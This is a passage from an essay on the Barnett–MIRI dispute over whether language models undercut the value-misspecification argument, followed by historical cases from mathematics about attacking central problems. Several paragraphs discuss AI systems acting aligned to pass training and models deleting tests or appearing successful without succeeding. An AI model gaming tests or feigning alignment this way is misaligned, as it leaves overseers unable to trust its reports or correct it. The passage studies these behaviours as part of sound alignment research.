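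Soares at first found it hard to see what Barnett was claiming, then suggested that both sides meant different things by specification. In his view, the difficulty was always to single out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that they still lead to good outcomes when a very powerful system pursues them as hard as it can. Working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labor and your car has a flat tire was never the difficulty. He thought that ordinary people can't single out such concepts directly, so matching their answers to moral questions doesn't achieve it either.

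Suppose a model that rates plans mistakenly calls one bad plan in 1,000 excellent. Someone who asks it about ten bad plans has about a 1 percent chance of seeing such a mistake. A system that searches a million bad plans for the highest rating will find about 1,000 that the model calls excellent, and it has no reason to avoid them. The same model could therefore be a good adviser to a person but dangerous for a superintelligence to optimize against.

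Soares also conceded that he did not consider value learning especially hard if designers could make indirection work. Indirection means pointing the AI at whatever careful people would endorse instead of listing everything people value, and he thought it was probably the best answer to the sheer size of human values. He estimated that the question of what to aim an AI at made up less than 20 percent of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was aiming it at anything at all.

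Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's main write-ups that used the broom example, said that nobody there had meant it as a prediction that AI systems would struggle to fill buckets. He said they were interested in a gap in the theory of rational agents, since filling a bucket sounds easy but nobody could write down a simple formal goal that achieves it without serious side effects. He thought they would probably have used the example even if the deep learning systems of 2016 could already fill buckets. He admitted that it had confused people and that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment.

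Bensinger also explained why he expected AI systems to learn facts more easily than good goals. If a system reasons badly about biology, training can find its mistakes, and correcting them will probably improve its reasoning about economics too. But a system that wants to calculate digits of pi can score as well as one with the intended goal by acting aligned. Hubinger has the same worry. A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they could reward good behavior as heavily as correct facts. The pi example is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that the system already plans around its training, which is a further claim about future AI.

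Wentworth defended MIRI's position with a thought experiment. He imagined a computer with unlimited computing power that answers questions by simulating the physics of whole universes. It could predict exactly how people would answer any moral question, but it would contain nothing like a concept of human values that its designers could select as its goal. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted this account in 2016 as readily as in 2023. He also said that neither they nor he had ever explained it particularly clearly, and that most of the historical arguments tried to fit it into flawed analogies.

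### Barnett's rejoinder

Barnett complained that all three MIRI researchers had answered a claim he had not made. They defended themselves against the charge that they had expected AI not to understand people, although he had written in the post that he was not making that charge. He later added a paragraph distinguishing understanding from specification, but the version they read already made that distinction.

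He did not think the whole problem had become easy. He said inner alignment seemed to be the "hard part", and that solving it completely would probably require at least a full understanding of how networks work inside. He did not think researchers were close to that. But he thought a good function for rating outcomes would supply much of what designers need to start with. They could use it to reward an AI in training, and if they had also solved inner alignment, they would be close to a human-level system with human values. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working. For superintelligence, people would still have to learn to supervise systems smarter than themselves, fix catastrophic bugs, and stop values from drifting over time.

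A defender of MIRI asked how this differed from dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The telephone didn't solve part of the alignment problem, but designers can put a model inside the training process and have it rate millions of actions, more cheaply than any human adviser could. That improves the speed and price of the judgments more than their reliability under pressure.

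Another reader raised a difficulty with Barnett's division of the problem. If "solving inner alignment" means training an AI to have exactly the goals people want and to keep them in entirely new conditions, then inner alignment is nearly the whole problem, and solving specification removes little of it. How much progress GPT-4 represents depends on where one draws the line between specification and inner alignment, which varies across the early texts.

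### What the early texts support

The texts support MIRI on the question of understanding. Bensinger in 2013, Soares in 2016 and the 2017 agenda all stated that a capable AI would, or could, know what people want without acting on it. Anyone who still claims that MIRI expected otherwise is mistaken, as Barnett also says.

On specification, they support Barnett. When Soares said in 2017 that Mickey had "left out" things he cared about, he was describing a flaw in the stated goal, which the broom pursued faithfully. The 2015 abstract lists specification as a separate challenge. In *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, a 2016 talk that MIRI published, Yudkowsky followed the question of why alignment is hard with a fable that Barnett describes as being about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function. Yudkowsky's "always in every instance" is therefore too strong, at least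 on the ordinary reading of these passages.

Both sides can quote the wishes essay, because Yudkowsky discussed both the length of the list and the genie's own values there. The confusion also has a deeper cause, which is that most of these writers pictured programmers writing a goal and the AI pursuing exactly that goal. Stating the goal and putting it into the AI's preferences are then almost one step, so people could describe the same difficulty either way without noticing. Developers of language models don't write a goal into the network, so for them the second step is the separate problem of inner alignment. One reader of Barnett's post described a similar shift, from MIRI's picture of an AI built from parts with no grounding in human values to developers starting from parts that already contain the relevant concepts.

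At least five claims have gone under the name of value specification or something close to it. Evidence from GPT-4 bears on them very differently:

| Claim | Who made it | What GPT-4 showed |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable AI won't know what people value | Nobody at MIRI | Nothing, because neither side believed it |
| Nobody can write out human values by hand | MIRI's 2017 agenda; Soares | Nothing against it, because GPT-4 learned from text and from people's ratings |
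| A function that judges everyday outcomes about as well as people do is hard to get | MIRI, on Barnett's reading | Strong evidence against it |
| A function that stays accurate while a powerful system searches for its mistakes is hard to get | Soares in 2023; the Arbital page comes close | Very little |
| Getting an AI to care about human values is hard | MIRI throughout | Disputed, because people disagree about how to tell |

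The dispute is over the third claim, and the texts don't settle whether MIRI made it. Mickey's broom and the burning building are everyday situations, so a reader in 2017 could easily have concluded that everyday judgment was the missing piece. But Soares's footnote about cats shows that he already thought a system might learn the concept, and the Arbital writer asked for much more than everyday judgment. MIRI's researchers seem to have presented something like the third claim to newcomers through their choice of examples, while holding the fourth and fifth themselves.

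This would have mattered to someone choosing a problem at the time. A mathematician who heard Soares in 2017 could have spent five years on formal ways to state ordinary human preferences, believing this to be critical work, only for language models to do much of it by 2023 as a side effect of learning to write. The same mathematician could instead have worked on making a system pursue whatever objective it had learned, which is still an open problem. Soares mentioned both tasks in a single sentence and did not say which he thought would remain a problem.

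### How the dispute continued

About a year after his post, in a review of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett said he had not changed his mind but had been careless with his wording. He restated his claim without relying on MIRI's terms, writing that many people around 2015 expected an AI to follow its instructions too literally and that current language models mostly don't. This claim is narrower and easier to defend, but it concerns how models behave under ordinary use, so it has little bearing on the last two rows of the table.

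Another reviewer thought that many people had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023, and blamed the defensive replies on people forgetting that they had. The reviewer could easily recall changing their mind since their teens but had much more trouble recalling major changes in their twenties and thirties, and suspected that other middle-aged people have the same trouble. They added that someone who reads Yudkowsky's early essays today knows what they say better than someone who remembers reading them in 2008. That is a good reason to go back to the texts, though an author's memory is still evidence about what he meant.

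The debate resumed in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post that revisited Yudkowsky's list of lethalities. It concerned his claim that nobody knows how to train a system to care about particular things in the world rather than its own sensory data or reward. In the story of the vault, this is the difference between wanting the diamond to be there and wanting the camera to show it. The post's writer found the argument irritating and compared it to the complaint that language models "just" predict the next word. He could imagine an AI building vast structures in space while a skeptic still asked whether it was only optimizing its sensory data.

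A commenter answered that a preference Claude expressed in conversation didn't show which kind of preference it had. The commenter also said that current models often try to look successful instead of succeeding, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's claim. The writer agreed to remove the section because he couldn't explain why he thought the argument was weak. A second commenter then argued that the same evidence pointed the other way, because newer models are less likely than earlier ones to delete a program's tests to avoid failing them, so developers have found some way to move models toward the real task.

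The first commenter replied that they had no confident view about which kind of preferences models have, and were claiming only that nobody knows what those preferences are and that nobody can reliably choose them. The second commenter accepted both claims but pointed out that they were two other items on Yudkowsky's list. If those are the claims worth defending, the item about sensory data has failed or at least needs new support. The two commenters got this far in a short exchange because the list states the items separately, which MIRI's authors had not done with value specification.

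In the same discussion, a participant who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing described a similar problem with forecasts of how fast AI would improve. Around 2018, this person had found it completely implausible that one AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. People now say that MIRI had only not ruled this out. The participant wasn't sure whether that was true, but knew that deferring to their own understanding of MIRI would have led to bad predictions. Another person pointed to a 2008 chapter in which Yudkowsky was openly undecided about speed. The participant's point is more useful to a newcomer, because mentees act on what they understand a mentor to have said.

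### Writing a claim that could turn out false

Nobody at MIRI stated the old claim in a form that GPT-4 could clearly have refuted. The early texts leave open how accurate the function had to be, how hard a system would push against it, and whether it had to exist before some particular level of AI. They also don't estimate how much of the total difficulty came from specification, which determines how much anyone should change their mind. If language models solved half of the specification problem, and specification was 20 percent of alignment, they removed 10 percent of the difficulty. If specification was half of alignment, they removed 25 percent. Someone who chooses the share afterwards can therefore make the same progress look larger or smaller.

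"Caring" needs the same treatment. One researcher asked people who say GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences how they know this, and what it would mean for the claim to be true or false. A respondent said that a complete emulation of a human brain would certainly count as caring, which doesn't help anyone judge a language model. Vojtěch Kovařík, who sympathized with MIRI, offered a more practical test. He thought current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the difficulty had always been making this robust as systems grow more powerful. He would change his mind to some extent if developers could build models that resist attempts to talk them out of their rules, without separate input and output filters.

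Barnett and Soares also tried to agree on a prediction. Barnett asked Soares to name a moral reasoning task that people can do but models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with indirect approaches like those that alignment researchers later proposed. Anyone could in principle run this test, but Soares called it only tangentially relevant, so neither result would have changed his view much on the main question. Barnett's phrase "about as good as humans" has a related weakness, since he did not say which people, on which questions, or who would judge.

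A mentor can avoid most of these problems by going one step beyond asking what would refute a claim, and writing the answer down with a date. Suppose she believes that the hard part is getting an AI to care about its rules when someone pushes against them. Her note might read:

- **Claim:** By the end of 2028, no developer will have a leading model that 50 skilled testers, given 100 hours each, fail to talk out of its rules, with all outside filters switched off.
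- **Confidence:** 85 percent.
- **Share:** I think this problem is about 70 percent of what remains to be solved.
- **If I'm wrong:** I will lower that share to 50 percent and stop advising newcomers to start here.

Colleagues who think that resisting testers shows nothing about caring should object when the mentor writes the note, and can propose their own test. Resistance to testers is still an imperfect measure, because a model could learn it without its goals being any better, and the mentor's figures are guesses. Some claims concern only systems far beyond today's, and she may have no test for those that would give a result in time to use it. She can then tell a mentee that she has only a hunch about the problem and no way to check it, which still gives the mentee more to go on than a newcomer at the 2017 talk had.

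## Have central problems in mathematics and science fallen to direct attack?

Mentors can rarely test a claim about the hard part quickly, so both sides also argue from history, sometimes with the same example. Soares cites the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck as someone who had to withdraw for years to rework the ideas of his field. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who prefers to approach the hard part indirectly, cites Grothendieck's habit of building general theory until a problem becomes easy. To learn from such a case, a newcomer needs to know whether the solver had the central problem in mind, whether the route was chosen because it led there, and who chose it.

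### Early work on Fermat's Last Theorem

In the 1630s, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvelous proof, which the margin was too small to hold. Nobody published a complete proof until 1995.

Corry (2007) argues in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* that leading mathematicians mostly ignored the problem in the centuries between its statement and its proof, though popular accounts describe an epic quest. Carl Friedrich Gauss told a friend in 1816 that the theorem held little interest for him as an isolated claim, since he could easily make up many others that nobody could prove or disprove.

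Sophie Germain was the exception. She taught herself mathematics at home because scientific institutions excluded women, and she became the first person to pursue a general strategy for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. She showed that if n and 2n + 1 are both prime, any solution must include a number divisible by n. In 1819 she described her plan to Gauss, who never replied. Adrien-Marie Legendre, who later published some of her results, advised her to work on something else. Corry thinks she concentrated on the theorem partly because she was cut off from the main research of her day. Legendre was right that her plan would not prove the theorem, but others built on it until the 1980s.

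### What Kummer was trying to do

In March 1847, Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When n is an odd prime, xⁿ + yⁿ splits into n factors if one allows complex numbers built from the nth roots of 1. Lamé argued that if these factors have no common divisor and their product is an nth power, each factor must be an nth power too. He derived a contradiction from this.

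The argument works for ordinary whole numbers because each of them splits into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville, who was in the audience, doubted that this held for Lamé's numbers. *From Fermat to Wiles* (Kleiner, 2000) illustrates the difficulty using only the even numbers. Among these, 100 is both 2 × 50 and 10 × 10, and 2, 10 and 50 don't split any further. If we add the number 5, both versions become 2 × 2 × 5 × 5.

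Ernst Kummer had already found that unique factorization fails for Lamé's numbers, and had restored it by adding "ideal" numbers to serve as the missing factors. He wrote to Liouville about this in April 1847. He went on to prove Fermat's claim for every exponent up to 100, and Richard Dedekind later developed the ideal numbers into a basic concept of modern algebra.

Kummer's ideal numbers grew out of Carl Jacobi's work on reciprocity laws, according to *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* (Lemmermeyer, 2011). These laws describe which numbers are squares, cubes or higher powers when only remainders count. The usual story is that Kummer invented ideal numbers to rescue his own failed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would support attacking a famous problem directly, but historians now think that story is false. Lemmermeyer places Kummer's early mistake in a paper about how certain primes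 factorize.

Kummer's letters differ somewhat on how long he had worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Extract from a letter from E. E. Kummer to Joseph Liouville*, he says that applying the theory to Fermat had occupied him "for a long time". About four weeks earlier, he had told his friend Leopold Kronecker that the proof was three days old, and that he had gone back to the equation only after finishing a book review. Lemmermeyer thinks Kummer had probably looked at the problem occasionally, and that it played no decisive role before March 1847.

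Kummer called Fermat's Last Theorem a "curiosity of number theory rather than a major item", in a passage quoted by Varma, and described higher reciprocity as the pinnacle of the subject. So he attacked the problem he considered central. Mathematicians remember him for his work on Fermat because later generations cared more about it. Anyone citing Kummer as evidence has to say whether they mean his work on Fermat or on reciprocity.

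### Andrew Wiles puts the problem aside

Andrew Wiles found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten and tried to prove it as a teenager. He stopped when he became a research student at Cambridge in the 1970s because, by Hamming's standard, he no longer had a reasonable attack. He told an interviewer in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that the available techniques were about 130 years old and didn't seem to reach the root of the problem, and that he could have spent years getting nowhere.

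Wiles's supervisor, John Coates, set him to work on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, in which y² equals a cubic expression in x. Together they worked on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the fractions that solve such equations, and obtained the first result to cover an infinite family of curves. Nautilus reports that Coates advised Wiles to avoid Fermat's Last Theorem. But in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016), Wiles said that perhaps he had told Coates of his interest in the problem, but he didn't remember. He called it "a wonderful coincidence" that elliptic curves later proved crucial.

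The conjecture was central to number theory and now carries a million-dollar prize. Coates picked a special case of it that a student could finish, a choice both Wentworth and his critics might have approved of.

Wiles then went to Harvard, where he learned about modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. He and Barry Mazur proved another major conjecture in number theory, but he did not intend any of this work to lead to Fermat's Last Theorem.

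### The link through Frey and Ribet

In 1985, Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an impossible elliptic curve. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p, and consider the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The gaps between these values are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which is cᵖ. Multiplying the squares of the gaps gives (abc)²ᵖ, an exact power of a whole number. This is the curve's discriminant, apart from a fixed factor of 16. The discriminant measures how the curve behaves at each prime, and ordinary elliptic curves don't have discriminants of this form.

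The modularity conjecture, which mathematicians had developed since the 1950s for reasons unrelated to Fermat's equation, states that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients comes from modular forms. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve could not come from modular forms. If the conjecture was true, Frey's curve could not exist, and so neither could a solution to Fermat's equation.

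Wiles heard about this at a friend's house and dropped nearly everything else to prove the conjecture. He was a professor at Princeton, and he told NOVA that his childhood dream had become respectable to work on because even partial results would be worthwhile mathematics. In 2016 he said that it is in some sense irresponsible to work on one problem and exclude everything else, but that he tends to work that way.

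He had no idea at first how to approach the conjecture, or even which branch of mathematics would provide the answer. He chose arithmetic methods partly because he knew them, and later admitted that he could have been wrong. He wrote in a note for the Shaw Prize that after five years he had reduced the problem to exactly the type of question he had studied at Harvard and in his first years at Princeton. He announced a proof in 1993. A colleague's question then led him to find an error in it, which he and his former student Richard Taylor got around in September 1994.

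Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports both sides. He succeeded through eight years of direct attack, and he tells young people to "always try the problem that matters most to you". But his tools came from more than a decade of work he had done for other reasons, and he thinks nobody in the nineteenth century could have found this proof. When Coates sent him to elliptic curves in the 1970s, it could not have been as a way to prove Fermat, because nobody yet knew of the connection.

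### The rising sea and Deligne's shortcut

Grothendieck compared a hard problem to a nut, which one can split with a hammer and chisel or soak until it opens in the hand. He preferred soaking, and also described the method as a sea that rises until it covers the land. The method's biggest test was a set of conjectures that André Weil published in 1949.

Weil's conjectures concern the number of solutions an equation has when only remainders matter. For an elliptic curve and remainders on division by a prime p, the number of solutions, including one extra point that mathematicians add to the curve, is always within 2√p of p + 1. When p is 101, the total is between 82 and 122. Mathematicians had proved a bound of this kind for curves, and Weil proposed a similar rule for equations with any number of variables, along with other regularities in the counts.

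Grothendieck and his collaborators rebuilt much of algebraic geometry and developed étale cohomology, a new way of assigning algebraic structures to shapes. With these methods, by the mid-1960s they had proved everything Weil had predicted except the last and deepest part, the general limit on how far the counts can deviate. Grothendieck planned to prove that part by first proving more general statements, which he called the standard conjectures.

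Pierre Deligne, Grothendieck's former student, proved the last part of the Weil conjectures in 1973 without using the standard conjectures. He combined the new cohomology with an idea from Robert Rankin's 1939 work on modular forms. Grothendieck was disappointed, because he had wanted the result to follow from the general theory. Most of the standard conjectures are still unproved, so if Deligne had waited for them, the problem might still be open.

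Grothendieck developed his cohomology largely to prove Weil's conjectures, so he is a poor model for someone who plans to do interesting work and hopes it will turn out to matter. His example also gives little support for assigning a newcomer the last step, because Deligne could take that step only with the theory that Grothendieck's group had spent years building.

### Two direct attacks that worked

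Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is a clear case of a long, direct attack. In 1904, Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982, Richard Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, which smooths out the shape of a space much as heat evens out in a metal bar. He hoped it would settle the question, but the flow can pinch a space until it breaks, and he couldn't control every kind of pinch.

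Perelman learned about this obstacle while working in the United States in the early 1990s. He had already solved a well-known problem in geometry, the soul conjecture, in a short paper. In 1995 he went back to Saint Petersburg and published almost nothing for years. In 2002 and 2003 he posted three papers that showed how to control the pinches, cut them out and let the flow continue. Other mathematicians spent about three years checking the proof.

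Perelman's work fits Wentworth's advice well, but Hamilton had already found an approach, and specialists agreed on where it got stuck. A newcomer to alignment usually has neither advantage, as the disagreements among senior theorists show.

The discovery of DNA's structure is a better example of newcomers choosing a central problem for themselves. In 1951, James Watson was 23 and Francis Crick hadn't finished his doctorate. Both were supposed to be working on proteins in Cambridge, but they thought the structure of DNA might explain heredity. Rosalind Franklin quickly saw that their first model was wrong, and the head of their laboratory told them to leave DNA to her group in London. He let them return to it early in 1953, after the chemist Linus Pauling proposed a structure that was also wrong. Within weeks they had the double helix, with help from Franklin's measurements, which they had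 seen without her knowledge.

Here the people with authority gave poor advice, and the newcomers did well to ignore it. Ignoring it was fairly safe because anyone could check a model against X-ray measurements and basic chemistry. Franklin rejected their first model within a day or so, whereas a newcomer with a wrong theory of agency might not learn that it was wrong for years.

### Proving that a method can't work

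Wiles compared a mathematician to a squirrel looking for nuts at the top of a tall tree without knowing which tree has them. It climbs about thirty feet up one tree, loses confidence, and tries another. If someone told it that the other trees had no nuts, it would keep climbing the remaining one. Wiles thinks ruling out the wrong approaches is crucial.

In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel directly attacked the famous problem of finding a general formula for equations of the fifth degree. He first thought he had found one, but discovering his mistake led him to prove, at 21, that no general formula using only ordinary arithmetic and roots exists.

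Computer scientists have done something similar with P versus NP, the question of whether solving problems is harder than checking solutions. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay asked what happens if every program can consult an imaginary helper, called an oracle, that answers certain questions in one step:

1. They described one oracle so powerful that solving becomes as easy as checking. With this helper, P equals NP.
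2. They described another that hides a secret string of digits, or none, at each length. Someone who has the string can confirm it with one question. Someone who has to find a string of 100 binary digits may need about 10³⁰ questions. With this helper, P does not equal NP.
3. Many standard proofs work unchanged whichever oracle the programs use. Such a proof would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't settle the original question.

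This is the relativization barrier, the result that Adam Shimi mentioned to Wentworth. It didn't settle whether P equals NP, but it showed researchers that they needed proofs that depend on how programs work inside. Around 1990 they found such a technique, which turns logical formulas into polynomials, and used it to prove theorems that the older methods couldn't prove. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique can't settle P versus NP on its own either. The problem is still open, but a student who starts on it today knows about several kinds of proof that won't work.

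A newcomer to alignment could aim for a result of this kind, but would first need a precise definition of the methods to rule out. Baker, Gill and Solovay could define exactly which proofs work with every oracle, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "methods that rely on human feedback".

### What mathematicians tell their students

The mathematician Terence Tao warns students on his blog against becoming obsessed too early with one big problem or theory. He says such obsession has worked out well only for people who had both a record of significant papers in the area and a secure job. He advises others to keep the big problems in mind and return to them occasionally, but to spend most of their time on more feasible work.

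Wiles met both conditions in 1986, while Watson and Crick met neither. Yitang Zhang is another exception, from mathematics. He had published very little and was a university lecturer in his fifties when he proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Tao's rule describes the usual pattern, and people who broke it and failed are much harder to find than Zhang.

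George Pólya's advice to try an easier related problem seems to conflict with another of his rules, the inventor's paradox, that a more ambitious plan may have a better chance of success. For example, suppose you want to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to a square. If you assume only that the first ten add up to some square, you can't tell whether adding the next odd number, 21, will give another. If you try to prove the stronger claim that the sum is n², you can assume that the first ten add up to 100, and 100 + 21 = 121, which is 11². The stronger claim is easier to prove because it gives you more to work with at each step.

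A reader of *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* suggested that the inventor's paradox supports working on worst-case alignment. It might, but Pólya required the ambitious plan to rest on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present". This is close to Hamming's requirement of a reasonable attack. Students who can see how the larger problem would help should try it, and students who can't should look for an easier one.

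Wiles doesn't choose between the two rules in advance when he advises doctoral students. He told Raussen that assigning a problem doesn't give a student much, because the hard thing after a doctorate is finding the next problem. He suggests an area and an initial idea, and the student helps decide on the right question after becoming expert enough to see it. The initial problem usually changes. This takes longer than the two weeks in which some alignment programs settle on a project.

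### Sorting the cases

| Case | Knew the central problem? | Chose the route because it led there? | Who chose the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germain on Fermat | Yes | Yes | Germain; Legendre later advised her to stop |
| Kummer's ideal numbers | Yes, but thought Fermat a curiosity | No, he wanted reciprocity laws | Kummer, building on Jacobi |
| Wiles before 1986 | Yes | No | Coates at first |
| Wiles after 1986 | Yes | Yes | Wiles, once Frey and Ribet had found it |
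| Grothendieck on Weil's conjectures | Yes | Largely, by way of general theory | Grothendieck |
| Deligne on the last of them | Yes | Yes | Deligne, who left Grothendieck's plan |
| Perelman on Poincaré | Yes | Yes | Perelman, following Hamilton |
| Watson and Crick on DNA | Yes | Yes | Watson and Crick, despite being told to stop |
| Baker, Gill and Solovay on P versus NP | Yes | They studied why routes fail | Baker, Gill and Solovay |

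Nearly all the people who finished these problems attacked them directly at the end, often with tools that others had made for different purposes. Rankin did his work in 1939, before Weil made his conjectures, and the mathematicians who proposed the modularity conjecture weren't trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Everyone in the table also knew what the central problem was, even while working on something else. Wiles understood at once what Ribet's result meant because he had never forgotten Fermat's Last Theorem. This supports teaching every newcomer about the hard part, including those who will start on something tractable, but it gives less support to assigning them the hard part. In none of these cases did a mentor hand the central problem to a beginner, and Legendre and the head of Watson and Crick's laboratory both advised against it.

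### Failures that nobody recorded

Historians have a much better record of the people who succeeded than of those who failed. Corry concedes that some mathematicians may have worked hard on Fermat's Last Theorem and published nothing because they got nowhere. He thinks the evidence points to a real lack of interest in the problem, but admits that the possibility of unpublished failures is difficult to refute. David Hilbert, asked why he had never tried, said he would need three years of study first and "I haven't that much time to squander on a probable failure", Kleiner reports.

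Indirect work has the same problem, because nobody records the thousands of side projects that never contributed to a major solution. Suppose 200 mathematicians attack central problems directly and 2 succeed, while 5,000 work on other things and 10 of them happen to supply a solution. A history book would then contain ten indirect successes and two direct ones, even though 1 percent of the direct attackers succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. Other invented numbers would favor indirect work, so counting famous cases can't show which approach succeeds more often.

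Experts also misjudge which problems are ready to be solved. Raussen's interview mentions that Hilbert expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in his lifetime. He didn't expect to live to see a solution to the seventh problem on his list. Alexander Gelfond solved the seventh in 1934, while Hilbert was alive, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

### Problems with a deadline

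Mathematics has no deadline. When Wiles put Fermat's Last Theorem aside as a student, mathematicians could have taken another century to prove it. Advocates of working on the hard part think alignment does have a deadline, because an unsolved problem could be fatal once AI becomes powerful enough. Tao's advice is meant to help a mathematician have a good career, not to make sure that anybody solves a particular problem by a particular date. In a field with a deadline, it might be better for some people to take risks that he would advise each of them to avoid.

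But the timescales are discouraging for both sides. Perelman finished about 20 years after Hamilton introduced Ricci flow, and nearly a century after Poincaré asked the question. Deligne's proof came 24 years after Weil's paper, even with Grothendieck's group working on the theory for much of that time. Wiles needed eight years after Ribet's proof linked Fermat's Last Theorem to the modularity conjecture, and that link came about 350 years after Fermat stated the theorem.

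A field can try to solve a problem sooner by assigning more people to it. If 50 researchers each had an independent 1 percent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But their chances are independent only if the necessary tools already exist. Wiles told NOVA that even if he was on the right track, he might have been "living in the wrong century", because the methods he needed might not have been invented for another hundred years. In that case, 50 people using his approach would all have been stuck at the same point.
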